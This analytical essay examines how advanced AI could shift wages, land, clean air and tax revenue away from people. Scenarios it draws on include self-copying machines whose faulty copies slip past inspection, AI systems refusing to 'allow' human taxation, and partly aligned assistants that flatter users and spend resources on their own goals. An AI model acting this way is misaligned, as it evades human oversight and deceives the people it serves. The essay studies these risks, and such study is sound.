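Comparative advantage is a reason for more hope. A surgeon who types faster than any secretary still gains by hiring one, because the surgeon can spend that time operating. AI systems that were better than people at everything might likewise leave some work to people and concentrate on what they did best.

In an interview with Pethokoukis (2022), *5 Quick Questions for … Economist Anton Korinek on AI*, Korinek accepts that the theory predicts gains from trade but says it does not guarantee that people can live on them. In the second row of the table, for example, people have jobs but earn only a quarter of what they need.

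Robots could push pay even lower than the $5 an hour that the clerk's AI rival charged. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* estimates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock could replace a worker paid $30 an hour and cover its cost in six weeks. If the robot lasted three years, it would cost about $1.14 an hour before electricity and repairs, far less than a person needs for food and housing.

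Wages could hold up if machines remained unable to do some essential work. Korinek and Donghyun Suh find that if automation is slow enough, there is always enough work for people and wages may rise forever, according to Marginal Revolution's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). But *AGI Scenarios* shows wages falling sharply, to what capital earns, once machines can fully replace labour at the margin. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, argue that "weak links", the tasks where productivity is still low, will restrain growth from AI. People who could do those tasks might earn a great deal for as long as machines couldn't do them. So the comparative-advantage reply depends on how fast automation proceeds and whether it is ever complete.

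### Machines that make copies of themselves

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) shows that AI systems could take over production without earning wages or owning anything. In its model, people own all the firms and control the electricity, which is in fixed supply. Each firm runs one machine, whose software makes it produce a set number of copies of itself, h, and then use its remaining capacity to make goods for people. Machines wear out after one period, so people get the most goods when h = 1, which keeps the stock of machines constant.

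Suppose a copying error creates a few machines with h = 1.01. If buyers can read the software, they will pay nothing for the faulty machines. Firms then have no reason to give these machines enough electricity to make extra copies, so the faulty type doesn't spread. If buyers can't tell the machines apart, every machine sells for the same price and gets the same electricity, and the faulty type takes over. The only stable outcome is then one in which machines make only more machines and people consume nothing.

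The surprising result is that partial transparency does not help. Suppose buyers get a slightly inaccurate reading of how many copies a machine made, and scrap the copies if the reading is too high to come from a normal machine. A faulty machine then multiplies in each generation by

h × (probability that its reading looks normal)

For example, if readings can be off by up to 0.1 in either direction, with large errors rarer than small ones, a machine with h = 1.05 looks abnormal about 12.5 percent of the time. Its line multiplies by 1.05 × 0.875, or about 0.92, and dies out. A machine with h = 1.01 looks abnormal only 0.5 percent of the time, so its line multiplies by 1.01 × 0.995, or about 1.005, and spreads. More accurate readings only reduce the size of the faults that can spread.

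The theorem does not cover how long this takes. In the example, the faulty machines need about 140 generations to double relative to normal ones. If the readings were ten times as accurate, even the fastest-spreading fault would need about 14,000 generations. The proof also assumes that errors become smoothly rarer towards the edge of their range. If every error up to 0.1 were equally likely, the 1.01 machine would look abnormal 5 percent of the time, and its line would die out.

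More importantly, nobody in the model can correct the software. *The Selfish Machine* objects that people choose which AI systems to keep and can select for obedience, much as they bred animals for tameness. It agrees that AI systems could be a grave danger if they reproduced without human supervision. Ely and Szentes are therefore more convincing about an economy where machines design and order their successors than about one where engineers inspect each new model.

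### Ten times the output and a fifth of the spending

Even if people never become poor, AI systems could outbid them for things in fixed supply. Suppose output grows tenfold while the human share of spending falls from 90 to 20 percent and the population stays the same.

| | Before | After | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 1,000 | 10 times |
| Human spending | 90 | 200 | 2.2 times |
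| Willingness to pay for clean air, at an elasticity of 0.6 | 100 | 161 | 1.6 times |
| Spending by AI systems | 10 | 800 | 80 times |

The income effect still works here, as people are more than twice as rich and would pay 60 percent more for the same improvement in air quality. But if people and AI systems each spend a tenth of their money on land, its price rises tenfold, and the human share of the land falls from 90 to 20 percent. People can buy far more manufactured goods, but they have less than a quarter of the land they had before, because when the supply of a good is fixed, a group whose share of total spending falls ends up with less of it.

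Air over a valley works in a similar way. Say the residents would together pay $100 million a year to keep industry out, and AI-run firms would pay $10 million to build there. After the growth, the residents would pay $161 million. If the firms' offer grew in line with AI spending, it would reach $800 million, and the residents could outbid them only if the human share of spending stayed above about two-thirds. The residents would also win if the firms' offer grew less than 16-fold, perhaps because deserts with plenty of sunlight suited AI systems better. Energy is less fixed than land, since people can build more solar panels and reactors, but these need sites too.

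Property rights change the result. If the residents own the valley, the firms have to buy it from them, and the payment is human income. The owners may prefer $800 million and a house elsewhere. Tenants get none of that money and have to pay higher rents. Korinek suggests a "human reservation", in which humans would hold restricted property rights to some resources. A rule against selling reserved land to AI systems would keep it in human use however much they offered, but the owners would forgo the sale money.

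Nobody owns the air, so without a rule the firms would pay nothing for polluting it. The type of rule would matter more as AI systems grew richer. A pollution charge of $20 million a year would keep out firms that valued the site at $10 million, but not firms that valued it at $800 million. A fixed limit on emissions holds no matter how much a polluter can pay, if the government enforces it and does not sell exemptions.

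### Taxing AI systems

Voters could also take back part of the money, starting with a tax on land. Korinek (2018), in *A Synopsis of My Work on AI and the Future of Humanity*, finds that when machines replace workers, the owners of land and other fixed resources end up with all the gains. A government can tax these resources heavily without shrinking their supply, because the land is still there after the tax.

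Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, expect the tax system to change in two stages. In the first, people earn little from work but still do most of the consuming, so governments rely on taxes on consumption and on fixed resources such as land and radio spectrum. In the second, autonomous AI systems use a growing share of output for purposes that involve no human consumption. A sales tax can't cover that output, so governments have to tax the AI systems' capital directly.

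Korinek and Lockwood treat this as a harvesting problem, like deciding how much timber to cut each year. An AI entity owns all the capital, K, which produces A·K a year, including the capital that has not worn out. The entity spends part of this on its own goals. The government takes a fraction τ of the rest, people live on the revenue, and the entity reinvests what remains. A higher tax gives people more now but leaves less capital to tax later. The best rate in the simplest version is

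τ = 1 − β

where β is the value people put on consumption next year compared with this year. If β is 0.96, the tax is 4 percent. It doesn't depend on how productive the AI entity is or what it wants.

The tax is larger than it sounds because it falls on the whole stock of capital, not just on the year's gain. Suppose K is 100, A is 1.25, and the entity is as patient as people are. It produces 25 units of new output, spends 5 on its own goals, pays 4.8 in tax and adds 15.2 to its capital. The human share of spending is only 19 percent, but human consumption grows by about 15 percent a year. Korinek and Lockwood put the best rate at about 11 percent if people are less willing to wait for later gains. That rate would raise the human share in this example to roughly half.

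People can therefore do well with a small share, at least in a model that leaves out land and air, which AI systems could use up. Korinek and Lockwood also do not consider taxes meant to discourage harm, such as pollution charges. A harvesting tax gives people the income they need to pay for clean air, but it does not stop anyone from polluting the air.

In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, a commentary on an earlier draft, Weinzierl (2025) distinguishes two versions of the second stage. If humans are still in charge, taxing capital should be easy. Most countries already tax dividends and corporate profits, partly because voters would otherwise see the system as illegitimate, and losing some investment would hardly matter amid such abundance. If humans are not in charge, Weinzierl asks why the AI systems would "allow" them to collect the tax.

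*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that humans could easily tax AI income at more than 50 percent. In the tenfold-growth example, a 50 percent tax on AI spending would raise the human share to 60 percent. The valley's residents would then pay about $312 million to keep industry out, but the firms could offer $400 million. A ban on building there would protect the residents even without a tax, so voters who want clean air would do better to ask for both the ban and the tax revenue.

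Both policies depend on a government that answers to voters. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a government might stop answering to them once it no longer needs their taxes and work, and Drago and Laine make a similar argument by comparison with oil states. Kulveit and colleagues add that redistribution could make matters worse, because people would then depend on the state for their income.

According to the critique, a gradual problem gives people time to notice it and respond, with better AI to help them. This assumes they will still be able to act once the problem is obvious. If their bargaining power shrinks along with their wages, they would do better to secure a claim on the machines while employers and governments still need people. Korinek and Lockwood suggest public investment funds and wide ownership of AI companies as preparation. Imas would make such stakes impossible to sell,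 so that anyone who loses their wage still has capital.

### AI systems that want what people want

If AI systems valued clean air as people do, their spending would add to the demand for it. In the tenfold-growth example, human spending is 20 percent of output. If about three-fifths of AI systems' spending also went to what people want, the total would reach two-thirds of output, the share that the valley's residents need.

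This reply assumes that developers can build such systems and will choose to. It also matters whose wants the systems serve, because an AI system that follows a factory owner's instructions may maximise profit without regard to the effect on neighbours. Kulveit and colleagues therefore argue that making each AI system follow its instructions is not enough, because the economy as a whole can still drift away from what people want.

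*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* doubts that the most powerful people could lose control this way, because truthful AI advisers would warn them and they would be few enough to reach an agreement. It gives a rough guess that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is a tenth as likely as either a catastrophe from misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power among humans. But people breathing polluted air could be just as badly off if a few indifferent owners held power instead of AI systems.

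The critique also describes a version, presented as more plausible, in which AI systems are only partly aligned and do not seek power. People choose assistants that flatter them and come to think it is fine for AI systems to spend some resources on their own preferences. Those who object use AI less and start fewer companies, so their share of the economy shrinks.

Korinek and Lockwood's model includes a hopeful case in which a non-profit AI system is built to benefit humanity and spends nothing on goals of its own. Each year it would give people a fraction 1 − β of its resources, about 4 percent, and reinvest the rest. But the model measures human welfare only by consumption, so a system that pursued only this measure would have no reason to keep the air clean.
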